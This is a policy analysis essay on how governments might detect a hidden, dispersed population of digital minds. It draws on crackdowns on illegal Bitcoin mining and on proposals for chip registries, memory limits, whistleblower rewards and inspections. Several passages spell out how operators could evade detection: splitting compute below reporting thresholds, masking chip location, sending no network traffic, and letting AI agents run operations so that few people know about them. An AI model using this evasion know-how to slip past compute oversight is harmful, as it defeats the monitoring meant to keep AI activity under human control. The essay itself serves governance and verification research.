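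Andersson Lipcsey and Negele stress that pooling does not add chips. It doesn't add secrecy either, because the plan relies on public permits, grid connections and agreements between governments. Facility monitoring should work well for networks like these as long as inspectors consider the sites together. Inspectors who looked only for sites above a gigawatt would miss all 23 in Epoch AI's design.

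### Who could assemble enough

The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that fears about dispersed training are overstated. They say that only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough computing for a frontier model, even across many locations. A government could track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent a lot of computing. Each site would still be large, and sites small enough to hide would need conspicuous amounts of cable to link them.

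Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. The chips are also concentrated geographically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar split between countries, and a shrinking share for governments and universities.

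Epoch AI doubts that internet training networks will catch up with the frontier this decade, which supports the same conclusion. However, Transformer cautions that reinforcement learning is easier to disperse than ordinary training because it needs fewer exchanges between chips.

However, these arguments concern frontier training, and a hidden population doesn't have to match the frontier. Its operator can copy a finished model and doesn't need special cables between sites.

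The amounts of hardware are much smaller too. On the figures above, a million minds with 32 billion parameters need 125,000 H100s if they have long memories, about 0.6% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, and about 16,000 if they have short ones. Owners other than the five big companies have roughly 5.8 million H100-equivalents, though Epoch AI has no full breakdown of who they are. The minds with long memories would need about 2% of those chips, which a medium-sized cloud company might have.

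Smuggling can keep large numbers of chips out of official records. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Most of these chips may well be in ordinary data centres whose owners the Chinese government knows, so this is weak evidence that anyone could hide them from every government. But the estimate suggests that a list of a dozen companies would leave out enough hardware to run millions of small minds.

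Heim and Pilz's argument is much stronger for brain-like minds. In practice, a million of them need several million H100-equivalents, which could be most of the computing that the five companies don't own. No small operator could collect that much unnoticed.

At the other extreme, an operator might not need AI chips. If a network had as many graphics cards as Folding@home had, and each was as good as an RTX 5090, it could host 280,000 minds with long memories or 3.6 million with short ones. It would have only about a twentieth of the computing power of Colossus 2.

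## Which signs dispersal removes and which it multiplies

An operator who spreads a digital population over many small sites has no large building to hide, but has to rent, equip and repair every site without arousing suspicion. Bitcoin miners have already spread out their machines this way in countries that ban mining or prosecute miners who steal electricity, so there is some evidence of how well searches for dispersed sites work.

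### Threshold signs and additive signs

Threshold signs appear only when a single site is large enough. They include high-voltage grid connections, concentrated waste heat, cooling plant and very large buildings. Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a 50 MW site has to get rid of about 50 MW of heat in one place, and its cooling equipment is easy to spot. The same heat spread over 100,000 homes would slightly warm one room in each.

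An additive sign grows with the number of sites. Each site needs hardware deliveries, somebody to install and repair the hardware, and usually a landlord. Rahman argues that a developer who trains a model at hundreds or thousands of sites needs a much larger workforce than one with a single data centre, which a small team could in principle run in secret. A larger workforce also includes more people who might reveal the operation.

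Dispersal raises the total number of chips only by making the computing less efficient. Each new site increases the number of purchases and deliveries, while each of them gets smaller.

This makes additive signs hard to use. A delivery of 700 data-centre chips to a warehouse might interest an investigator, but one graphics card arriving at a flat would not. Small signs become evidence only when someone links thousands of them to the same buyer, technician or bank account. If volunteers host the minds on computers they already own, there may be no purchases or leases to connect, which leaves the number of people who know something as the main additive sign.

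### One 50 MW workload at three scales

Suppose a workload draws 50 MW. By the previous section's figures, that would power about 36,000 H100s in data centres, enough to run about 285,000 minds with 32 billion parameters each and long memories. The table divides the 50 MW in three ways, using Kryś and colleagues' estimate that 100 MW equals the draw of about 80,000 households, or 1.25 kW each.

| Arrangement | Households with the same use as one site | Ordinary load of roughly that size |
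|---|---|---|
| One site of 50 MW | 40,000 | A large paper mill |
| 50 sites of 1 MW | 800 | A large hospital or medium-sized factory |
| 100,000 devices of 500 W | 0.4 | A small electric heater |

The single site has every threshold sign. Its operator has to arrange the grid connection with the utility, often years in advance, and most countries probably have so few customers of this size that inspectors could visit them all.

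A 1 MW site would hold about 700 H100s. The utility would know the customer's name, but it might have thousands of other customers of that size, and the cooling units would look much like those on other commercial buildings. Investigators with access to meter data could narrow the search, because computers can run at the same level day and night while most hospitals and factories use less power at night. Cold stores and some factories also run around the clock, so many innocent sites would remain.

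A 500 W device that runs continuously uses 4,380 kWh a year. An American household draws about 1.25 kW on average, so the device would raise its electricity use by 40%. A typical British home uses only about 2,700 kWh a year, so the device would more than double its use. The utility could see the increase but would have trouble identifying the cause, since an electric car can add nearly as much.

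False alarms would make a search of household meters very expensive. Suppose the 100,000 devices are in a country with 30 million homes, and a test of meter data catches half of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the other homes. The test would flag 50,000 homes with a device and about 299,000 without one, so investigators would have to visit about seven homes for each device they found. The 1% is a guess, because Ansari notes that nobody has published a false-alarm rate even for detecting AI training from power data.

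Repairs are one sign that dispersal multiplies. Rahman cites Meta's rate of roughly one hardware failure per 50,000 hours of chip operation. At that rate, 36,000 H100s in one building would fail about 17 times a day, and on-site technicians would handle the repairs. A 1 MW site would have a failure every three days. The 100,000 devices would fail 48 times a day, each time in a different home. Some failures need only a restart, but home hardware probably breaks more often than Meta's.

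The comparison is also too favorable to dispersal because it holds power fixed. Hosting the same 285,000 minds on home graphics cards would take about 200 MW and 285,000 PCs.

### The chance of finding at least one site

Suppose investigators have a chance p of finding any given site in a year, and that finding one site makes no difference to their chance of finding another. They miss a given site with probability 1 − p and miss all n sites with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

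chance of finding at least one site = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For 50 sites with a 2% chance each, this is:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

The investigators have a 64% chance of finding at least one site. But on average they find 50 × 0.02 = 1 site, or 2% of the total. The table applies the formula to the three arrangements, with invented values of p.

| Sites | Chance of finding a given site | Chance of finding at least one | Average share of sites found |
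|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 50 | 2% | 64% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 99.995% | 0.01% |

With 100,000 devices, the investigators are almost certain to find at least one. On average they find ten, and the other 99,990 keep running.

Time helps investigators find one site more than it helps them find the whole population. Rahman notes that the risk of detection grows the longer an operation runs, which pushes people who are training a model in secret to finish quickly. A digital population might run for decades. If investigators have a 2% chance of finding each of 50 sites every year, they are more than 99.99% likely to find at least one within ten years, but on average they would find only about 18% of the sites. An operator who opened one new site a year would replace the average loss.

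### From one site to the rest

The value of a first find depends on whether it leads to the other sites. If q is the chance that a discovered site exposes the whole population, then:

chance of exposing the population = 1 − (1 − pq)^n

With 50 sites and p at 2%, the chance is just under 10% when q is 10% and about 40% when q is 50%. An operator may therefore be able to survive being found quite often, as long as the sites reveal little about one another.

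Rahman thinks evidence from inspecting even one site can expose a whole training operation. However, training with the newest methods continues when some sites drop out, so Rahman advises the authorities to inspect suspected sites at the same time instead of one by one. A population of separate minds is even harder to stop by inspecting one site at a time, because losing a site affects only the minds on it and the inspection warns the operator.

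The formulas assume that the sites are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose all 50 sites got their hardware from one supplier, and investigators can find them only through its records, which they have a 2% chance of examining in a given year. Each site still has a 2% chance of discovery, but the chance of finding at least one falls from 64% to 2%, and if investigators find one, they find all 50. In practice, they could also find individual sites by luck, so a shared supplier adds to the operator's risk. Shared software has a similar effect if a flaw in it lets investigators recognise every machine that runs it.

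Investigators may also miss every site for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that their method doesn't work at all on this kind of site, and that otherwise it has a 4% chance of finding each one. The average chance per site is still 2%, but the chance of finding at least one of the 50 falls from 64% to about 44%. When sites tend to be found or missed together, 64% is the upper limit.

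### Bitcoin mining in China after the ban

China banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) estimates where mining takes place using location data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing and share the rewards. According to these data, mining in China fell to almost nothing in July and August 2021, then jumped back to 30.47 exahashes a second in September, or 22.29% of the world total. In January 2022 the share was 21.11%, which works out at about 40 exahashes a second.

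At 50 joules per trillion guesses, which is plausible for machines of the time, sustaining the September total would have taken about 1.5 GW, thirty times the 50 MW workload.

The Cambridge Centre doubts that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks many never stopped, and made their machines appear to be abroad until they felt safer. If so, the figure of almost zero was badly wrong, and anyone who relied on it in August 2021 would have concluded that the ban had worked. The Centre names off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites among the main ways that miners avoided the authorities. Its later figures are also uncertain because miners can disguise their location. They put 3.06% of the world's mining in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, although the Centre knows of no significant mining in either country.

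*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) describes a Chinese government notice of September 2021 that ordered officials to analyse abnormal power use and inspect large data centres in person. But the communications regulator in Jiangsu province found miners through their internet traffic. It identified 4,502 internet addresses that were exchanging data with mining pools and together using about 260,000 kWh a day. The average was 2.4 kW per address, which is less than many single mining machines draw and about as much as two American homes use. A search of grid data might easily have missed loads that small.

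Jiangsu's miners were a small part of the total. In November 2021 the security company Qihoo 360 counted about 109,000 mining addresses active in a day. If each used as much power as those in Jiangsu, together they would have drawn about 260 MW, far below the 1.5 GW that the Cambridge figures imply. The comparison is very rough because one address can serve a whole warehouse.

The ban did not end mining in the longer run either. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025), citing Reuters, put China's share at 14% in October 2025, the third largest in the world. The network had passed 1,000 exahashes by then, so China's share was over 140 exahashes, more than three times the figure for January 2022. But much of this mining was in provinces with plenty of energy, such as Xinjiang, and some of it used spare data-centre capacity. Local officials may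 well know about these sites and tolerate them, so the revival is weaker evidence about hiding than the events of 2021. It may be better evidence of how long governments keep enforcing a ban.

### Electricity theft in Malaysia

Malaysia's campaign targets miners who steal electricity. The government told parliament that it had found 13,827 premises doing this between 2020 and August 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *TNB lost RM4.57bil to illegal bitcoin mining since 2020* (2025). It put the loss to the national utility, TNB, at 4.57 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion. At roughly half a ringgit per kWh, the stolen power averages about 180 MW over the period, more than three times the 50 MW workload. Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, a telecoms expert at the University of Malaya, told the German broadcaster DW that the figure was probably a lower bound because it covered only premises that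 the authorities had found and inspected.

According to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026), police seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, or about 25 machines per raid. If each machine drew 3 kW, the average site used 75 kW, the same as 60 of the households in the table. Police made 629 arrests, about one for every five raids, so they usually seized the machines without catching the operators.

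Malaysian authorities found illegal bitcoin mines partly by their heat. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes drones that scan for warm spots above shops and abandoned houses, officers with handheld power sensors, and residents who report strange noises. The government has also encouraged tip-offs, according to Malay Mail (2025), and the electricity utility TNB is testing systems to detect unusual electricity use. TNB also keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspected premises, which could help it spot recurring names.

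These methods suggest that threshold signs can reveal fairly small sites if someone looks closely enough. Rahman writes that heat and power would not expose training sites below a proposed reporting limit of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s in a data centre draw about 22 kW, a little under a third of the typical load at the sites raided in Malaysia. Rahman is probably right about satellites, but a drone over the right street might well detect a 22 kW heat source in an empty shop. The police would first need a reason to search that street, and a 500 W device would be far too small to find this way.

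A case from July 2026 shows how staff can link several sites. The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that police arrested a manager and two technicians who ran 71 machines in houses and a shop. The four premises were in three towns and were all rented through a third party, and the group had been operating for about a month. Each technician looked after about 35 machines. At that ratio, the 100,000 devices would need some 2,800 technicians, though a technician who only did repairs could probably cover many more.

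Raids don't seem to keep miners away for long. The Star's *Perak Tengah cops seize 62 crypto mining rigs over RM60,000 electricity theft* (2026) reports raids on two operations in the town of Seri Iskandar in July 2026. Astro Awani's *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar* reports that police seized another 48 machines there in November. The new machines may have belonged to different people, but their owners still thought mining in the town was worth the risk.

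### What electricity meters can catch

Some evidence on meter data comes from Russia, where the telecoms company MTS has run a statistical model on smart-meter readings since 2021, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. MTS says the model has detected several hundred illegal mining farms since the start of 2024, and the company recorded 15% more farms in 2025 than in 2024. These numbers come from MTS's own patent announcement, which doesn't specify which patterns the model detects. The increase could reflect better detection, more mining or both.

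Researchers who study electricity theft use similar methods. *EnThM* (2026) proposes comparing each customer's readings, taken every 15 to 30 minutes, with that customer's running average. It reports high accuracy on benchmark data that include daily and seasonal changes. A test like this can show that a household's use has changed, but someone has to visit to find out why.

Most of the illegal miners caught through their power use ran much bigger loads than one home computer. Russia's household tariffs have a band that ends at 3,900 kWh a month, partly to stop miners from using cheap domestic electricity. A 500 W device uses about 365 kWh a month, less than a tenth of that. The Russian and Malaysian cases are therefore fairly good evidence that investigators can find sites that draw tens of kilowatts, but they are almost no evidence that investigators could find a mind running on a single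 graphics card.

### Where mining is a poor guide

Several differences make a hidden digital population harder to find than illegal mining. The Malaysian miners stole their electricity because, according to Azzuhri, mining has only made sense with stolen or extremely cheap power since April 2024, when the number of new bitcoins that miners receive fell sharply. Theft leaves a gap between the electricity that a utility delivers to a street and the total on the street's meters. Someone who creates minds for reasons other than profit may be happy to pay for the electricity, which would leave no such gap.

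Mining machines are also easy to recognise. A police officer who finds 18 of them in a locked house knows what they are for, but graphics cards could be rendering a film, and someone would have to examine the software to find out what they were doing.

Probably the most serious difference is that anyone can estimate the computing power of the whole Bitcoin network. The mining pools also have some idea of where that power is, and together these allowed the Cambridge Centre to tell that mining in China had survived. There is no comparable total for a digital population, so investigators could close a hundred sites without knowing whether ten or ten thousand remained, or whether there had ever been any others.

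Other differences help the investigators. Most miners work for themselves or in small groups, so investigators learn little about the rest by catching one. A digital population has one operator or one plan behind it, and something usually connects the sites, even if it is only the person who pays for them. A government might also search much harder for minds that could be suffering than for people with unpaid electricity bills.

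### Network traffic

The authorities could detect the miners in Jiangsu because the miners contacted mining pools, whose internet addresses can be looked up. Digital minds don't need to contact any public service. They may exchange data with one another or with their operator. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a monitor can see which addresses exchange data, when and how much, but can't read the contents.

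How much investigators can detect depends on what the sites do together. A large mind split between homes is the most conspicuous case. If it generates 100 tokens a second through a pipeline and each activation is 32.8 KB, every home has to upload about 26 Mbit/s, or 280 GB a day. Few households upload that much, so traffic might help investigators find such minds. However, most pipelines over home connections are much slower and would upload less.

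Rahman calculates that sites with up to 16 H100-equivalents each could jointly train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP while exchanging less than 40 Mbit/s per site. That is less than an average American home connection can upload (57 Mbit/s) or download (310 Mbit/s). Rahman concludes that the technical conditions favour the people who are hiding, and expects monitoring by internet providers to achieve very little against private groups or states.

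Investigators might do better if they could combine traffic records from many places. Kryś and colleagues discuss compute structuring, or splitting a workload across sites or providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. They suggest that investigators could link the parts by looking at how much data a group of machines exchanges and with which addresses. But a single cloud provider sees only its own part, so providers would have to share information. Ansari describes software that, in cooperating data centres, recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Accuracy falls when the work is spread across providers, and nobody has systematically tested such software against people who disguise their workloads. It also looks for training, which a digital population may never do.

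Independent minds exchange the least data. Each site has to download the model only once, and the 32-billion-parameter model is smaller than many computer games. After that, a mind producing 100 tokens a second would upload about 35 MB a day if it sent every word to its operator, roughly the size of a minute of high-definition video. If the operator cared only that the minds existed, the minds could send nothing, and traffic monitoring would not find them.

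An operator who wants the minds to do useful work has to collect the results. If the sites send their results over the internet to one place, that shared destination links them. Investigators who have seized one machine might learn where it sent its results, then ask internet providers which other customers send data there. Traffic records are therefore likely to be more useful for finding the other sites once one is known than for finding the first.

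## Tracking chips, purchases and people instead of buildings

To find the first site of a dispersed population, a government would probably do better to track the chips, money and, usually, staff that an operator needs wherever the sites are. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, nearly all meant to catch secret AI training. They work less well for finding minds that are already trained.

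### What the rules cover

Existing thresholds for AI computing apply to training. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, with penalties of up to $1 million. A US executive order of October 2023 also used 10^26 FLOP, but the next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

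*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's Act, the revoked order and the UK's non-statutory code, and found that none of them puts a duty on inference. This is already a gap for ordinary AI, because a model can often do more by attempting a problem many times. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one go might take only 10^24 in one that tries repeatedly. The gap is complete for a digital population, because someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs a million copies of it does no training.

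Thresholds can also apply to hardware. The revoked order covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster that size could host 800,000 minds, each with 32 billion parameters and a long memory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty, sets a far lower limit, requiring governments to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by very fast links, or work together on the same job over a network. The treaty would also ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of training above 10^22.

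A hardware limit applies regardless of what the chips are used for, so the treaty would cover any large site that hosts minds. But a site at the limit of 16 H100s can host 128 minds with long memories, so a million such minds would fit into about 7,800 sites. If the minds at different sites exchange nothing, it isn't clear that the sites would count as a cluster. The draft forbids breaking up an existing cluster to avoid registration, but an operator who set up small sites from the start might break no rules. The draft also says that governments can't stop people from using models whose parameters are already public, and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. A ban on digital populations would therefore need a separate rule, probably a limit on the total hardware that one operator may use to run minds across all sites.

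### Splitting work to stay below a limit

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. Bank customers who want to avoid a report sometimes break a large deposit into several small ones, which is called structuring. Compute structuring means splitting up a large amount of computing in the same way, so that each part stays below the threshold.

Suppose cloud providers had to report every customer who rented more than 1,000 H100s. An operator who needed 10,000, enough to run 80,000 minds with long memories, could avoid being reported by renting 500 from each of 20 providers under different company names.

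The providers could notice the operator only by pooling their records. Ansari describes a scheme in which each provider counts a customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A central body could add up the counts, but it would also have to know that the 20 companies had the same owner. The scheme therefore depends on identity checks like those used by banks. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on such checks was moving too slowly.

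Structured training also leaves traces in network traffic, but Kryś and colleagues point out that a developer could disguise the pattern by lengthening the time between exchanges. The parts of a digital population may never exchange anything, so common ownership could be the only link between them. Cloud records would not cover chips that the operator owned rather than rented.

Rahman calculates the hardware cost of exceeding each training threshold within two years, using sites of no more than 16 H100-equivalents each. The hardware would cost $1.6 million for the treaty's 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for the EU's 10^25 and $3.8 billion for California's 10^26. The number of sites needed rises from two for the treaty's threshold to more than 4,700 for California's. The California cost is the least certain, because nobody has tested dispersed training near that scale.

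### Registering chips and checking where they are

A chip registry records who has each AI chip and where it is. Under the draft treaty, governments would have to submit a register of their clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved the chips, and would keep a broken chip on the register until its destruction had been certified. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to their data centre.

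Rahman thinks registries are especially effective against dispersed training because dispersal wastes computing, so the developer needs more chips. With 100 Mbit/s connections, for instance, training with 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much as it would in one data centre. A digital population can largely avoid this waste, because an H100 can run as many independent minds of modest size at a 16-chip site as at a giant one. Its operator therefore doesn't have to buy many more chips to disperse it.

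Future chips could also help to prove where they are. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a built-in secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so:

maximum distance = 100 km × round-trip time (in ms)

A chip that responds to a server in 3 ms is at most 300 km away from it. The operator can delay the response to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer. Using several servers can narrow down the area. Rahman thinks a government could use such checks to find the sites of a training network. That seems optimistic if timing is the only evidence, because it can show that a chip is near a certain city but not which building it is in. However, if many chips suddenly stopped responding, that would be a useful warning.

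Offline licensing might work better against hidden populations. Each chip would stop working after a set time unless the authorities renewed its licence, which could disable even a chip that nobody ever found. Rahman also discusses chips that can exchange data quickly only within an approved group, but this restriction would do little against minds that each fit on one chip.

Today's chips have none of these controls. The draft treaty estimates that developing controls a competent state would struggle to defeat would take two to five years, and that engineers could then add them to existing chips in another one or two. Rahman is less hopeful and says that chips without suitable firmware (the basic software built into them) can't be upgraded. Until someone solves this, a registry of existing chips relies on honest declarations and searches for undeclared chips.

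Those searches get harder as clusters get smaller. According to the draft treaty, clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. It says that the difficulty of finding 1,000 is uncertain, and that fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. It sets the limit at 16 chips, partly because a lower limit would be even less practical. This limit places little burden on other people, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and hardly any individuals own that many.

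### Limiting memory as well as speed

A limit on computing speed alone favours old chips with a lot of memory. Fifty A100s with 80 GB each are slightly slower in total than 16 H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory, compared with 1,280 GB for the H100s. Rahman recommends counting a cluster if it exceeds either the speed or the memory of 16 H100s. The published text of the draft treaty already does this, although Rahman describes it as counting only speed.

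For training, the memory limit reduces the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. To get a model of the same quality, a developer would need about five times as many sites, and training with 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more. This makes training harder for a determined developer, but not impossible.

The memory limit works fairly well against digital populations, because the number of minds a site can host depends mainly on memory. Fifty A100s could host about 400 minds with long memories, while a site with 1,280 GB could host only 128, so the operator would need about three times as many sites. The limit is less effective against large models, since a trillion-parameter model takes about 500 GB and would still leave room for the memories of roughly 40 to 80 minds.

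The number of cards allowed on a site also depends on which kinds of memory count. Rahman's version counts only the high-bandwidth memory in data-centre chips, so that film studios can run rendering farms without registering them. Gaming cards use a different kind of memory, so an operator could put about 75 RTX 5090s on one site before reaching the speed limit. Those cards would have nearly twice the permitted memory, but none of it would count. The treaty's wording covers any accelerator memory and would limit the site to 40 cards, but it would also affect more film studios.

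### Following the money

Large purchases leave records with banks, suppliers and tax offices. Rahman estimates that training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B at unregistered sites would require about $441 million of hardware. He argues that governments in market economies could easily detect private spending that large. Authorities already look for bank deposits split up to avoid reporting rules, and they could similarly audit organisations they suspect of undeclared spending on computing.

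At Rahman's prices, a site with 16 H100s costs about $800,000, including servers and networking. A million minds with long memories would cost around $6.3 billion, and a million with short memories around $830 million. An operator who spent that much through one company would run a big risk of detection. But a thousand minds with short memories would cost only about $800,000, which plenty of small businesses spend on equipment.

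Financial records are much less useful if volunteers lend their own computers, or if a government runs the project from a secret budget. Rahman doesn't rate the burden of financial checks, but it is probably modest if investigators audit suspects instead of examining everyone's purchases.

### Paying people to talk

Whistleblower programmes depend on people who know about a project and are willing to report it. The usual model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10–30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. By May 2026 the US Senate had passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. Rahman proposes a similar programme for secret training runs, and a government could extend it to cover reports of hidden digital populations.

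The penalties would have to be large. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, as in California, a reward of 10–30% of the penalty comes to at most $100,000–$300,000. A well-funded operator could easily pay an employee more than that to keep quiet.

Whistleblowing puts almost no burden on people who aren't involved. It works immediately, without new chips, and Rahman expects it to work better as the number of sites and staff grows. Its main weakness is in detecting state projects, because an engineer on a secret government programme can't easily contact a foreign regulator and may face prison or worse for trying.

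### Inspecting at short notice

In a challenge inspection, inspectors arrive with little warning at a site they suspect. According to Rahman, the United States and Russia carried out 18 such inspections a year at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. A site that hosts independent minds may contain much less evidence about the rest of the operation than a site in a training network.

Inspecting 7,800 sites at that rate would take more than 400 years. National police can work much faster, as Malaysia's raids on Bitcoin miners show, but they still need some reason to pick a site. They are also little help if their own government is the operator.

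Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree, so it seems that either could block an inspection of itself.

### Do the measures add up?

The table gives Rahman's ratings of how well each measure would work against dispersed training. It leaves out financial records, which Rahman discusses but does not rate.

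| Measure | Against non-state operators | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |

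Rahman recommends the first four. Bandwidth caps would make dispersed training far more expensive. With connections of 10 Mbit/s instead of 100, the hardware needed to reach 10^25 FLOP would cost $2.8 billion instead of $31 million. But a government would have to impose the caps on practically everyone, and they would do almost nothing against independent minds. A 16 GB model takes less than four hours to download at 10 Mbit/s, and the site may hardly need the connection again.

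Rahman concludes that no single measure would stop a determined state, but that registries, whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make dispersed training detectable again. The measures can reinforce one another. For example, a memory limit forces the operator to use more sites, which need more purchases and more staff, and each extra employee might talk.

The case for tracking chips, purchases and people is fairly convincing for private developers who need thousands of new chips. It is less convincing for states, because none of the recommended measures is rated above medium against them. The ratings are also the judgement of one researcher, Rahman, whose employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the draft treaty.

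*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more systematic and draws on 18 interviews with experts. It proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance without the others:

- Security features inside AI chips, which could keep trustworthy records of what the chips do.
- Devices that intercept the data passing between chips.
- Sensors that measure power use and similar signals, so that inspectors can compare a chip's activity with what its owner declared.
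- Whistleblower programmes.
- Interviews with staff.
- Intelligence gathering by national agencies.

The technical layers still need a lot of research, and a skilled cheat could get around them today. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on detecting projects that use thousands of chips for several months, including chips that one operator has spread over many places. A population of a million minds with long memories would clearly fall within this range. But 2,000 chips could host 16,000 minds with long memories or 122,000 with short ones, so a fairly large population could be close to the bottom of the range. According to the paper, security features in chips and devices that intercept data might still work against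 small-scale use of advanced models, but the other layers of verification probably would not, because such projects need few people and a small amount of computing could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

It also warns that a verification system is only as strong as its weakest part. For a dispersed population, the weakest part is likely to be finding the undeclared chips, since investigators can't attach a sensor to a machine they don't know about. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This applies to large populations in registered data centres, but much less to populations outside them.

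### Home computers, old chips and AI staff

Small minds can avoid chip registries by running on home computers. An RTX 5090 has about a fifth of an H100's computing speed, and the draft treaty calls only for governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. Someone could buy four of these cards at once without reaching that level, and volunteers who already own them wouldn't have to buy anything. The treaty acknowledges that governments might not be able to monitor consumer computers and that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway.

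Existing data-centre chips are also a problem. Even a registry that located 99% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would miss 200,000, enough to host 1.6 million minds with long memories. The treaty's argument that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, applies equally to populations.

The registry should become more complete over time, because chips wear out and an operator who needed replacements would have to buy newer chips that inspectors had tracked from the factory. A long reflection might last for decades, so a registry with many gaps in its first year could eventually be quite good. However, the operator could replace data-centre chips with gaming cards if minds small enough to run on them would suffice, and developers keep finding ways to achieve the same abilities with less computing. By the treaty's estimate,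 the computing needed to train a model with given abilities falls threefold each year. To keep pace, the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall below one in three years.

Whistleblowing may also work less well than it would for training, because few technicians would be needed. At Meta's failure rate, the 125,000 H100s that host a million minds would fail about 60 times a day. Thirty technicians could handle every failure if each made two visits a day. The operator could manage with fewer, since repairs can wait when the minds are independent.

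AI agents can take over much of the remaining work, including ordering equipment, paying bills and running servers. People still have to install the machines, but a courier or an electrician doesn't need to know what they are for. Only a handful of human witnesses might then understand the operation. The digital minds, possibly a million of them, would also be witnesses, but the operator controls what they can send and might not tell them where they are.

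Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern inference directly, including monitoring how customers use a model. Fifteen already use some commercial technology. But they mostly depend on the cooperation of the company that runs the model, and that company would be the one operating a hidden population. Ansari judges none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in their coverage.

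### Would this mean governing all computing?

Some critics think the whole approach is misconceived. Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology argues that AI is simply something networks of computers do. His paper *It's Just Distributed Computing* examines five proposals for governing AI and finds that they would require control of data, computing power, networks and software, which he says means "total control of distributed computing" in practice. An earlier version of the argument, *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), warns that some proposals would concentrate enormous power, which could backfire on their supporters. Mueller would regulate particular uses of machine learning instead.

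Getting governments to take part is also a problem. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) says that every government and computer company would have to comply with a pause in AI development, and that each would have a strong incentive to cheat. Even with perfect detection, the governments that complied could not enforce the pause on a powerful government that didn't.

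MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, replies that worldwide agreement isn't necessary, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter and detect secret projects elsewhere. Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls still matter, and that smaller groups find it hard to catch up because fast memory can make up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. As long as a few companies make the best chips, governments can control most of the supply without controlling every computer. Ansari cautions that this concentration may not last, and that controls that depend on it could take years to develop.

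Mueller's objection seems weak against rules for minds that need a lot of expensive hardware. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would affect almost no one, and a human brain emulation would need about 20,000 chips. Regulating only the use, by banning digital populations and leaving other computing free, would still require detection, since somebody has to find violators.

The objection is much stronger for small digital minds. Sastry and colleagues note that the digital economy is about a tenth of US GDP and has grown partly because people can mostly use computers without permission. A registry that covered every machine able to run a small language model would include gaming PCs and many laptops. Enforcing it would come close to the control over all computing that Mueller describes.

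## What a hidden remainder would mean for enforcement

Tracking chips, money and staff would still leave some hardware unaccounted for. How much this matters depends on what a government wants detection to achieve. There are at least three possible aims:

1. Prevent anyone from creating even one unauthorised digital mind.
2. Keep hidden populations below a certain size.
3. Stop a hidden population from growing into something that nobody can reverse.

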